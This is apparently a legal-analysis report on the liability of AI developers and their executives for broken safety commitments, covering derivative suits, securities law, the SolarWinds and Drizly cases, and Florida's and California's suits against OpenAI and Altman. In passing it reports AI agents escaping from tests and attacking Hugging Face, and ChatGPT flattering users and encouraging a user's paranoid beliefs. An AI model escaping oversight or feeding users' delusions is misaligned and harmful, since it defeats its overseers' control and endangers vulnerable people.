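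A missing decision path therefore puts directors at risk only when the gap extends to the board itself. If the board has a functioning committee and the confusion is lower down, it probably protects directors, because bad news gets lost before it reaches them. Executives are more exposed, because an officer who knew about a violation and kept it from the board would have done much the same thing Fairhurst was accused of. The sensible precaution for directors is to discuss safety regularly and keep a record of those discussions, as Weil Gotshal (2021) recommended after the first Boeing ruling.

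A shareholder would struggle to argue that OpenAI had no oversight system, since it has the Safety and Security Committee. A case over the Hugging Face attack would depend on what the directors had heard beforehand. OpenAI detected irregularities in May, about two months before the attack. If managers told the committee about escaped agents and it let the tests continue without better monitoring, a shareholder would have the beginnings of a claim. If nobody told the committee, its members could rely on the SolarWinds ruling.

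### Who could sue?

Only a shareholder can bring a derivative suit, and in Delaware the shareholder must have owned shares at the time of the alleged wrong and keep them while the case continues. Safety campaigners usually own no shares. When Public Citizen and three other groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in November 2026 over their models' loss of control, they relied on California's consumer law (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

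The table shows which company's shareholders could sue over each developer's conduct. Listings and states of incorporation are as of the start of 2026.

| Developer | Whose shareholders could sue? | State | Listed on a stock exchange? | Public benefit corporation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC | Delaware | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Anthropic PBC | Delaware | No | Yes |
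| xAI | SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026 | Texas | No | No |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Delaware | Yes | No |
| Meta | Meta Platforms | Delaware | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Amazon.com | Delaware | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Microsoft | Washington | Yes | No |

Directors of private companies have the same oversight duty as directors of public ones. Blue Bell was privately held, and Foley's *Expansive Interpretation of Caremark Creates Challenges for Private Company Boards* warned other private company boards to take notice. Anyone can buy a share in Alphabet and sue, though only over wrongs that occur after the purchase, whereas a private developer's shareholders are mostly founders, employees and large investors, who have usually put in money because they want the company to grow quickly. An employee who has only options is not yet a shareholder, so they cannot sue.

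The OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors of OpenAI Group and held about a quarter of the company when it restructured in 2025. The Foundation exists to pursue OpenAI's mission, so in theory it would be an ideal shareholder to sue the Group's directors for failing to oversee safety commitments. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board, so they would be deciding whether to sue themselves. The Foundation has no shareholders of its own, which leaves the attorneys general of California and Delaware to supervise it.

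SpaceX's shareholders would face a harder task under Texas law. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies, and some others that opt in, block derivative suits by anyone with less than a set stake of up to 3%. A claimant against such a company's directors must also prove something like fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law. SB 53 could still help a claimant prove a knowing violation. Washington state law governs Microsoft's directors, and Washington courts often look to Delaware's decisions.

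### Do public benefit corporations owe the public more?

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public benefit and the interests of people whom its conduct materially affects. This gives a board more freedom to delay a profitable model on safety grounds, but it does not give the public a legal way to object when the board chooses not to.

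Delaware law makes the balancing duty almost impossible to enforce. Only shareholders can sue over it, so people harmed by a model cannot. The shareholders suing must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if the company is listed, shares worth $2 million if that is less. In a private company valued at $500 billion, they would need a stake worth $10 billion. If the same company went public, they would need only $2 million. These thresholds apply only to claims about balancing, so a smaller shareholder could still bring an ordinary oversight claim.

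Even a shareholder with a large enough stake would probably lose. Directors satisfy the duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest and made a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. Unless the company's charter says otherwise, a director without a conflict who gets the balance wrong has not been disloyal, so an exculpation clause would cover the mistake.

Under terms OpenAI accepted from Delaware and California in October 2025, its directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. An email in which a director cited revenue as a reason to skip a safeguard would therefore be more damaging at OpenAI than at Anthropic, where directors may weigh both. The two states' attorneys general seem more likely than any investor to act on such an email.

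### Who ends up paying?

Directors very rarely pay out of their own pockets. Delaware does not let a company reimburse its directors for a judgment or settlement in a derivative suit, because the company itself receives the money. Directors' and officers' insurance covers these payments instead. But the policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing once a court has made a final finding of it, so both sides have a reason to settle first. A settlement lets the claimant collect from the insurer and spares the directors a judgment they might have to pay themselves.

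Insurance can also give claimants a reason to sue. The D&O Diary's *New Microsoft Derivative Lawsuit* (2026) points out that a directors' policy would not normally cover copyright infringement, but may cover a claim that directors breached their duties by allowing it. A shareholder could similarly claim that directors breached their duties by allowing the company to break its safety framework.

Officers are less protected than directors in one respect. Delaware has allowed exculpation clauses for senior officers since 2022, but they do not apply to derivative suits. A chief executive who approves a release with gross negligence could therefore be liable even without bad faith, while the directors who failed to stop it would not be. If a framework names the chief executive as the decision-maker, as OpenAI's does, a shareholder would know whom to accuse. But the board would still control the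 lawsuit unless the shareholder could show that the board was not impartial.

The board loses that control if the company fails. After the drug maker Teligent went bankrupt, its successor sued former directors and officers for neglecting compliance with federal drug rules. Mondaq's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* reports that the court let most of the claim proceed in September 2025 because it belonged to the company and no shareholder had to overcome the board's control over it. Directors of a developer that collapsed after an AI disaster could face a similar suit.

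Courts dismiss most oversight claims. Several survived in the two years after the Blue Bell ruling, but Debevoise notes that the Court of Chancery has dismissed claims against a number of boards since 2023. The few that survive can lead to large settlements, because directors would rather settle than go to trial. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Chancery Rejects Dismissal of Caremark Claims Against Walmart's Officers and Directors* (2023) made this point about a case over Walmart's handling of opioids, but said that outright victory remained very difficult.

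By May 2026, no Delaware court had ruled on an oversight claim about AI risk, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026). Shareholders have begun to file AI cases elsewhere, but these concern training data. In April, a shareholder sued Adobe's former chief executive and 13 other current and former directors and officers in California (The D&O Diary, *AI-Related IP Litigation Triggers Follow-On D&O Lawsuit*, 2026). Similar suits followed involving Microsoft in June and Apple in August (on Apple, see Law360, *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement*). In November, an Alphabet shareholder accused 13 directors and officers of an "unlawful business strategy" of using copyrighted works and people's voiceprints, according to Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Shareholder Sues Pichai, Page, Brin and Board Over AI Training*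 (2026).

Nobody appears to have filed a derivative suit over a broken safety framework. Copyright is an easier basis for such a suit because the claimants can point to an established law that the company allegedly broke and to the expensive lawsuits that followed. All four companies are also publicly traded, so they have many small shareholders with little loyalty to management. OpenAI and Anthropic, which disclosed the most serious testing incidents of 2026, began the year with far fewer shareholders who might want to sue.

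## Can investors sue over false statements about AI safety?

Investors can sue over a false safety statement, but usually only if it mattered to the company's value and the share price later fell. They have to prove that the company misdescribed something, but not that it broke its safety framework. Under US securities law, they can sue mainly for fraud in any statement that reaches investors, or for errors in the document a company files before it sells shares to the public.

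The second route became much more important in 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in its IPO in June, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in its own in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Both companies began the year with few small shareholders, but now anyone can buy their shares.

### Fraud under Rule 10b-5

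Rule 10b-5 is the main federal rule against securities fraud. An investor has to prove that someone made a materially false or misleading statement, knew it was false or was reckless about it, and caused the investor a loss. The investor must also have bought or sold shares in reliance on the statement. Courts usually presume reliance for widely traded shares, on the theory that the price already reflects public information. The rule also covers private companies such as OpenAI, but their investors normally have to prove that they relied on the statement.

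A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. When the fact concerns an event that might not happen, courts consider both how likely the event is and how much it would matter. Suppose a skipped safety test creates a 1% chance of a disaster that would halve the value of a $1.5 trillion company. The expected loss is $7.5 billion, but the company could argue that investors ignore differences of only 0.5% of its value. Harm to the public counts toward materiality only to the extent that it would affect investors.

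Intent is usually the hardest part to prove. Investors' complaint must allege facts that make guilty knowledge at least as plausible as any innocent explanation, and they normally cannot demand the company's documents until a judge has allowed the case to proceed. They therefore depend heavily on leaks, former employees and official investigations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, can subpoena documents before it sues and does not have to prove reliance or loss.

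Private investors also have to show that the share price fell because the truth came out. They would have no case if a developer admitted skipping a test and its shares did not fall, which might happen if some investors welcomed the faster release.

A developer that says nothing is fairly safe under this rule. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that pure silence is not a misleading statement, so a developer does not commit fraud merely by never saying who approves its releases.

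### Errors in a registration statement

A company must file a registration statement, which describes its business and risks, before it sells shares to the public. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, the company is liable if the document contained a material error or left out a material fact that it needed to include. Buyers do not have to prove that anyone meant to mislead them.

The chief executive, the finance chief, the chief accountant and a majority of the directors have to sign the registration statement. Buyers can sue everyone who signed, any director who did not, and the banks that sold the shares. Unlike the company, these defendants can escape liability by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the document was accurate.

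The signatures on a registration statement partly make up for a safety framework that names nobody. xAI's framework does not identify anyone who can approve or stop a release, but Elon Musk had to sign SpaceX's registration statement as its chief executive. If a registration statement misdescribes how a developer tests its models, buyers know from the signatures whom to sue. The signatures identify who vouched for the description, but not who approved a model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves its Risk Reports, but that job alone does not require him to sign anything under securities law.

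Section 11 compensates buyers only for losses below the original offering price. Anthropic's was $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). Someone who bought a share at $100 and sold it at $85 could recover nothing under Section 11. If they sold at $60, they could claim up to $23, minus any part of the loss that Anthropic proved had another cause. At $83 each, $81.3 billion buys about 980 million shares, so every dollar of recoverable loss per share could cost Anthropic up to $980 million, compared with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation under SB 53.

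Many safety statements are opinions, such as "we believe our safeguards are adequate". The Supreme Court ruled in *Omnicare* (2015) that an honest opinion in a registration statement can still mislead buyers if it omits important facts about how the company reached it. A developer that called its safeguards adequate without having tested them would be vulnerable to a claim on this basis, even though "adequate" is vague. Omitting one engineer's disagreement probably would not be enough to make the statement misleading.

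Promises about the future are harder to challenge. Congress protects listed companies' forecasts and plans if they come with meaningful warnings, but it excluded first-time share offerings from that protection. Courts apply a similar but less certain rule of their own to those offerings.

### SEC v. SolarWinds

The SEC's case against SolarWinds is the best guide to how a court might treat a safety framework. SolarWinds is the software company whose directors defeated an oversight claim after Russian hackers compromised its products. In October 2023 the SEC sued the company and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud. The main document in dispute was a "Security Statement" on SolarWinds' website. Like the early safety frameworks, it was a company's own account of its precautions, written mostly for people other than investors.

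Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the Motion to Dismiss Ruling in SEC v. SolarWinds* lists five practices covered by SolarWinds's statement: access controls, passwords, network monitoring, secure software development, and compliance with a cybersecurity framework from NIST, the US standards agency. On 18 July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case but let the claims over this statement go ahead (Prager and Sarlitto, 2024, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds*).

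Judge Engelmayer relied mainly on access controls and passwords. SolarWinds had said that it gave employees only the access they needed and enforced complex passwords. The SEC alleged that the company had granted administrator rights widely and used weak passwords. Taking those allegations as true, as a judge must at that stage, he wrote that SolarWinds "fell way short of even basic requirements of corporate cybersecurity health", as quoted in McDermott Will & Emery's *SEC Faces Headwinds in SolarWinds Cybersecurity Litigation*. The company had written the statement for customers, but that made no difference because investors could read it too.

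The SEC also objected to blog posts, podcasts and press releases in which SolarWinds stressed its "commitment to high security", according to Cleary Gottlieb's *SDNY Court Dismisses Several SEC Claims Against SolarWinds and its CISO*. Engelmayer found these statements to be puffery and dismissed the claims based on them. The same defence protects general boasts in consumer law. Both sets of claims alleged the same security weaknesses, so the outcomes differed because of the statements' wording.

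He also rejected the claims over SolarWinds' first announcements of the hack and its warnings to investors about cyber risk. Fenwick's *SEC v. SolarWinds* notes that he accepted the SEC's general theory that a risk warning can itself be misleading, but he found that SolarWinds had warned investors adequately.

Brown remained a defendant. According to Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement*, the judge decided that the SEC had alleged enough to suggest that Brown knew the Security Statement was false or was reckless about it, and that his knowledge counted as the company's. A safety chief who approves a false description of a developer's testing could be in the same position.

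The case never reached trial. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) reports that the two sides announced a settlement in principle in July 2025, but the SEC permanently dropped the case on 20 November without explaining what had changed. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says the dismissal was discretionary and does not necessarily reflect the agency's position on other cases. No court decided whether the Security Statement was false. Investors had more success with their own fraud suit, which SolarWinds settled for $26 million in 2022.

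### Precise controls and general aims

Engelmayer's ruling does not bind other judges, but it suggests that precise safety claims carry more legal risk than general ones. xAI's statement that evaluations are "a precondition for release" resembles SolarWinds' claims about passwords, because investors could use company records to prove it false. OpenAI's claim that it can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds is even easier to test. A promise to keep risks "acceptable" is closer to a "commitment to high security". Vague wording probably protects a developer better against investors than against the FTC, which is more willing to read factual claims into general assurances.

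SolarWinds, however, was describing its existing practices, while a safety framework often describes what the developer plans to do. As in ordinary fraud law, a sincere promise does not become fraudulent when the developer later drops it, so an investor would need a false statement about current practice. SB 53 requires large developers to make statements about current practice in a transparency report for each new model.

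Intent can also be harder to prove when no single person is in charge of safety decisions. The SEC could use Brown's alleged knowledge against SolarWinds because he was in charge of security. If one employee at a developer writes a safety claim and another knows it is false, an investor may struggle to show that the company lied, since many judges are reluctant to combine what different employees knew. But a company that published important safety claims without anyone checking them might look reckless. Investors suing the company under Section 11 mostly avoid this problem, because they don't have to prove that anyone there knew the claim was false.

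### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026 and priced its shares on 18 November. The filing devoted 90 pages to risk (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). It warned that the company's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and listed Dario Amodei's reputation among the risks to the business (Nolan, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). An investor who bought shares after these warnings would find it hard to claim that the company hadn't disclosed the danger.

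Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down both the danger and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. He reads it as saying that Anthropic will let in outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. That is close to Anthropic's published Responsible Scaling Policy, so investors would have trouble arguing that the filing misdescribed the policy on this point.

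Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says on its cover that the company's legal structure is "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility, which is probably too general to support a legal claim. The cover also makes more specific statements. It says that the Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the board, and that a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Investors who buy the shares could sue if either statement were false. Because they would have so little voting power, suing is one of the few ways they could challenge management.

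Investors might also sue because a developer was more careful than they expected. Twelve days after Anthropic priced its shares, Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models. If the shares fell below $83 because of the pause, buyers might ask whether the company had already planned it when it sold the shares. Nobody appears to have produced evidence that it had. Anthropic could also point to the prospectus cover, where it told buyers that it must balance their financial interests against those of people its conduct affects.

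The most closely watched safety statement in the filing concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic meets the policy's threshold when it observes or expects its overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's contribution is a plausible cause.

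In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in its study of Anthropic, thought the company had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

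### METR and the August risk report

METR examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data and staff. It also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below two in the private version and thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher, but said the overall speed-up could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a figure of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

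METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The date of any crossing is hard to settle because the policy's wording allows Anthropic to meet the threshold by expecting faster progress, before it has observed any.

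METR's criticism raises a question about disclosure, but nobody appears to have accused Anthropic of violating securities law over it. The public sentence matched the company's central estimate. An investor could argue that a definite "not yet" concealed how close and uncertain the estimate was, which is the kind of omission that can make an opinion misleading. But METR's estimate was very uncertain too. Its team mostly thought progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed by October, but said it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

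The timing would also make a lawsuit difficult. METR published its findings on 5 November, and five days later Anthropic said it had met the threshold, so both facts were public before it priced the shares. Anyone who bought privately after the August report would have to prove fraud and a loss, and explain why news of faster progress would lower the price when many investors would probably welcome it.

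Investors cannot easily check who was right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that this made METR's work harder to verify, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other labs speed up. That concern is reasonable, and investors also have a stake in protecting trade secrets, but the redactions leave them relying on METR's judgement, an arrangement METR itself considered less than ideal.

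### Enforcement over exaggerated AI claims

The SEC and federal prosecutors have pursued several companies for exaggerating their use of AI, a practice known as "AI washing". In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. In January 2025 the SEC found that Presto Automation, which sold ordering software to drive-through restaurants, had not told investors how much human help the software needed. Presto paid no penalty.

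The case of Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, is more serious. Prosecutors charged him with fraud in April 2025, after he had raised over $42 million from investors. They allege he said AI completed customers' purchases when contractors in the Philippines were doing it by hand. Nate was a private company, so the case shows that founders can face such charges even if their companies aren't publicly traded.

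These cases concerned what the software could do, not whether it was safe. They were unusually simple to investigate because the question was whether the software or a person had placed the orders. A false claim that a developer had run a bioweapons test would be about as easy to check. The SEC does not appear to have brought a case over a developer's safety framework. But in February 2025 it set up a unit whose tasks include combating fraud involving AI, so dropping the SolarWinds case did not mean it had lost interest in false claims about technology.

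### Lawsuits against listed developers

No shareholder appears to have sued Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or SpaceX for securities fraud over statements about severe AI risks. The most useful comparisons are two cases about user data. Facebook, now Meta, warned investors that someone might misuse its users' data. Shareholders sued, alleging that Facebook already knew at the time that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. A federal appeals court let that claim proceed in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in 2024 without deciding the issue. Alphabet agreed in 2024 to pay $350 million to settle a suit accusing it of hiding a flaw that had exposed Google+ users' data.

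A similar claim could succeed against a developer that warns investors its agents "could" escape from a test when serious escapes have already happened. This is one of the better ways for investors to challenge vague wording, because the claim depends on what the company knew when it gave the warning, not on how strict its framework was.

Lawsuits over statements about the safety of AI products have been harder to win. In 2024 a federal judge dismissed a suit by Tesla shareholders who said the company had exaggerated the safety and abilities of its driver-assistance software. Shareholders of Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft would face a further problem, because these companies earn most of their money outside AI and one skipped test may not be material to the share price. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, but Microsoft's shareholders generally cannot sue OpenAI over its statements because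 they did not buy OpenAI's shares.

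## When can an executive be held personally liable?

An executive can be personally liable for a broken safety promise if they took part in the wrongdoing or ordered it, and sometimes if they only had the power to stop it. Holding the top job is not usually enough. Some duties and liabilities come with the job, such as an officer's oversight duty and a chief executive's liability for signing a registration statement, but those protect the company and its investors. Regulators, customers and people harmed by a model have to rely on the executive's own part in the wrongdoing or power to stop it.

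### Personal participation

Under American common law, an officer who commits, directs or authorises a wrongful act is liable for it alongside the company, even when acting on the company's behalf. The claimant does not have to "pierce the corporate veil", which means persuading a court to ignore the company's separate existence because its owners have abused it.

The California Supreme Court applied this rule to carelessness in *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986). Frances T. lived in a housing complex with a crime problem and had installed extra outdoor lights. The board of the owners' association ordered her to remove them, and an intruder attacked her after she switched them off. The court let her sue the directors personally. It said directors could be liable if they directed or took part in the careless act, or if they should have known that something under their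 control could hurt people and unreasonably failed to act.

On that reasoning, a chief executive who knows that a test environment is leaking could be liable for leaving it running, even if they never approved a particular test. But the ruling concerned physical injury. A subscriber who lost only their subscription fee would probably need a different claim, such as fraud or a breach of consumer law.

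### The FTC's test

The FTC can hold an individual responsible for a company's deceptive practice if that person took part in it or had authority to control it. In most federal courts, that is enough for an order telling the person to stop. To make them pay, the agency must also prove that they knew the claims were false, were recklessly indifferent to whether they were true, or suspected they were probably false and avoided finding out. A federal appeals court used this test in 1989 against two men who ran Amy Travel, a company that sold misleading holiday vouchers by phone.

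Authority is easy to infer at a small company, where one person may write the advertisements and sign the cheques. At a large company, the FTC usually needs more than a job title to show it. The FTC did not charge Mark Zuckerberg in the 2019 Facebook privacy case, and two of its five commissioners objected to the settlement partly for that reason. But executives of large companies can still be held liable. In September 2025 a judge ruled that two senior Amazon executives would be personally liable if the FTC proved that the company had enrolled customers in its Prime service unlawfully. Amazon settled days later for $2.5 billion.

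The best precedent for an AI developer is probably the case of Drizly, an alcohol delivery company owned by Uber. In 2018 a Drizly employee posted login details for the company's cloud servers online, and outsiders used the servers to mine cryptocurrency. Two years later a hacker stole data on about 2.5 million customers. The FTC alleged that Drizly had claimed its security was appropriate while neglecting basic precautions. It also accused the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, of hiring senior people for other jobs but never putting a senior executive in charge of security.

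Rellas had therefore left the kind of gap that some AI companies leave in their safety frameworks, and the FTC treated it as his own failure. The settlement became final in January 2023. For ten years, it requires him to set up a security programme at any future company he leads or owns most of, if the company collects data on more than 25,000 people. He paid no money, and because he settled, no court ruled on the FTC's theory.

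Commissioner Christine Wilson dissented from naming Rellas, arguing that the FTC was substituting its own judgement about a company's priorities for the company's. That objection has some force, since a chief executive cannot supervise everything. It is less persuasive when the executive has neglected catastrophic risk and the company itself calls that risk one of its main concerns.

### Criminal liability under *Park*

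Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, a few American laws make an executive guilty of a crime they neither committed nor knew about. The leading case is *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees. Federal inspectors found rats in its Philadelphia warehouse in 1970 and in its Baltimore warehouse the next year. Conditions in Baltimore were still bad when the inspectors returned. Park said he had left the problem to competent subordinates. The prosecutors answered that after Philadelphia he knew his system of delegation was not working.

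In United States v. Park (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president, who had been fined $250 for food safety violations. It held that officers are responsible if they had the power, by virtue of their position, to prevent or promptly correct a violation and did not. An officer can escape conviction by showing that they were powerless to prevent it.

Penalties can be more serious than Park's. In 2015 a judge sentenced two egg company executives, Jack DeCoster and his son Peter, to three months in prison each over a salmonella outbreak, although prosecutors had not proved that either man knew the eggs were contaminated. An appeals court upheld the sentences the next year.

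The responsible corporate officer doctrine would suit AI safety, because a chief executive normally has the power to stop a release. But it only works with a law that makes the violation an offence without proof of guilty knowledge. Congress created such offences for food and drugs, and the Clean Water Act expressly covers responsible corporate officers. No comparable American offence covers breaking an AI safety framework. A California appeal court extended the doctrine to civil penalties in 2008, in a case about a leaking underground fuel tank, so the state's attorney general could conceivably use it to seek penalties from an executive under SB 53. The attempt would probably fail, because SB 53 imposes its penalties on large frontier developers and does not mention their officers.

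Another California statute requires a manager who knows of a serious concealed danger in a product or business practice to report it to the state's workplace safety agency and warn affected employees. Failing to do so is a crime. The statute applies only if an agency already regulates the danger and there is a substantial probability that it will kill or badly hurt someone in foreseeable use. A skipped evaluation would rarely meet those conditions.

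### Florida's case against Altman

Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier named Sam Altman in nine of the ten counts he brought in June 2026. Four of the nine are consumer-law counts. In the other five, he accuses Altman of negligence, gross negligence, selling a defectively designed product, failing to warn users and creating a public nuisance. The tenth count, for fraud, is against OpenAI alone.

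Uthmeier has fitted his allegations to the legal tests. He says that Altman "personally directed" ChatGPT's design, development, safety policies and deployment, and personally chose which features went into production. If true, those allegations cover both participation and control. But they are general, and a court will want to know what Altman decided and when.

The most specific allegation concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Uthmeier says the company brought the launch forward to the day before a Google announcement and cut months of safety testing to one week. He alleges that Altman personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. He quotes an employee who said OpenAI planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". OpenAI said in 2024 that it had not cut corners on safety, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff.

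Uthmeier says that in December 2022 Altman assured the board that a safety panel had approved features of the forthcoming GPT-4, and that the directors later learned some had not been approved. In 2023, Altman allegedly told OpenAI's president that a new model did not need a safety review, citing advice from the company's lawyers. The general counsel replied that he was "confused where sam got that impression".

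These two episodes could help to show knowledge, because an executive who misreports whether a review took place at least knows that the company is supposed to hold one. They would not prove that ChatGPT harmed anybody in Florida. The evidence is second-hand so far. Uthmeier took much of it from a New Yorker investigation, press interviews and testimony in other lawsuits, and he will need witnesses or documents to prove it.

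OpenAI's safety framework alone would probably not have been enough to take the case against Altman this far. The current text gives the chief executive or a delegate the final decision on deployment, which helps establish control, but it doesn't show that Altman had refused a request for more testing. That information came from former employees and journalists.

### What Florida has to prove

On the consumer-law counts, Uthmeier must prove that OpenAI did something deceptive or unfair, and then connect Altman to it. Florida courts hold individuals liable only if they took a direct part, but the statute requires courts to give great weight to federal rulings on the FTC Act, so Uthmeier can also argue for the control test. To collect a penalty from Altman, he must show that Altman knew or should have known that the conduct was unfair or deceptive. This is easier to show than the knowledge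 the FTC must prove to recover money.

Negligence is harder to prove, because Florida courts do not hold an officer liable merely for having general administrative responsibility. Uthmeier has to show that Altman himself was careless and that his carelessness caused harm. For GPT-4o, that means showing that proper testing would have uncovered the dangerous behaviour and that OpenAI would have fixed it.

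The timing of later updates makes this difficult. Uthmeier blames the rushed launch for a model that several users relied on before they died or became delusional. But according to the *Amended Complaint* that Tech Justice Law Project filed for a Canadian user called Allan Brooks, OpenAI expanded the model's memory of past conversations in April 2025, nearly a year after the launch. That month it also admitted that another update had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic". Brooks's crisis began the next month. Altman could reply that a longer test in 2024 would not have caught a change that OpenAI made in 2025. Uthmeier's case would be stronger with evidence that Altman also approved the later updates despite warnings.

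The two defective-product counts look weakest against Altman personally. Product liability law mainly covers businesses that make or sell a product, and Altman can argue that OpenAI, not he, did both. He can also use the defence that OpenAI raised in a separate lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company told the court it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

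The Next Web reports that Uthmeier has also been conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI over that shooting since April 2026. The investigation does not appear to have led to charges against Altman.

### Can Florida sue a Californian executive?

Altman lives in California, so a Florida court can hear a case against him only if he has some connection to Florida. In *Doe v. Thompson* (1993), Florida's Supreme Court held that the Texas-based head of 7-Eleven's parent company could not be sued in Florida for negligence after an attack at one of its stores, because he had made his decisions elsewhere and on the company's behalf.

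That precedent could well defeat the negligence counts against Altman. The rule has an exception for fraud and other intentional misconduct, so Uthmeier will probably stress that Altman knowingly misled people. But Uthmeier left Altman out of the fraud count, which weakens that argument.

Other AI founders have tried this defence. In 2024, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and its founders in Florida after her 14-year-old son Sewell killed himself. Both founders argued that they had no connection to the state (Mealey's, *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit*, 2025). One of them, Noam Shazeer, renewed his motion to dismiss the case on that ground, and Garcia opposed it in a filing she cited in her testimony to the US Senate (Garcia, 2025). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court considered the argument.

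OpenAI tried to move Florida's case to federal court because one count relied on a federal children's privacy law. Uthmeier called the move "preposterous", according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT as*. A federal judge sent the case back in September (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). If the claims against Altman survive, a state jury may therefore decide what he knew. No court appears to have ruled on those claims yet.

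The emergency order that Uthmeier requested later that month would cover Altman as well as OpenAI, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. An order against a company normally also binds officers who know about it, so naming Altman would matter most if he left OpenAI and started another AI company. The order might then follow him, as the FTC's order follows Rellas.

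### California's hundred unnamed defendants

California Attorney General Rob Bonta took a more cautious approach in November, suing two OpenAI entities and "Does 1-100". A Doe is a placeholder for a person or company whose identity or role the claimant does not yet know. California law lets a claimant replace a Doe with a named defendant later and often treats the claim against that defendant as if it had been filed on the original date.

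To hold an individual liable under California's Unfair Competition Law, Attorney General Rob Bonta must show that the person personally took part in the practice or had nearly complete control over it. He says OpenAI obstructed his investigation, so he may not know who removed the agents' safeguards, who approved the tests or who saw the signs of escape. He can question OpenAI's staff under oath first and add individual defendants later.

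The confusion about roles may have helped OpenAI's executives so far, since Bonta's complaint names none of them, but he may add them later. Waiting lets him avoid months of argument about whether Altman belongs in the case. Florida named Altman from the start, accepting that delay to put pressure on him and perhaps to gain publicity.

### How private claimants describe Altman's role

Private plaintiffs have made much the same allegations as Florida. Tech Justice Law Project alleges Altman knowingly sped up GPT-4o's launch "while deliberately bypassing critical safety protocols". It sued in Los Angeles on the basis that he lives in California, which avoids the jurisdiction problem.

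The estate of Suzanne Adams sued Altman in December 2025. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, had killed her and then himself after ChatGPT encouraged his paranoid beliefs, according to the lawsuit. Fortune (2025) reports that the estate accuses Altman of personally overriding safety objections, and Microsoft of approving the release despite knowing that OpenAI had cut the testing short.

Soelberg's own estate has sued OpenAI and Altman separately in federal court. Courthouse News reports that a judge let that case go ahead, deciding only that it did not overlap too much with the state court case. He did not decide whether Altman was personally at fault.

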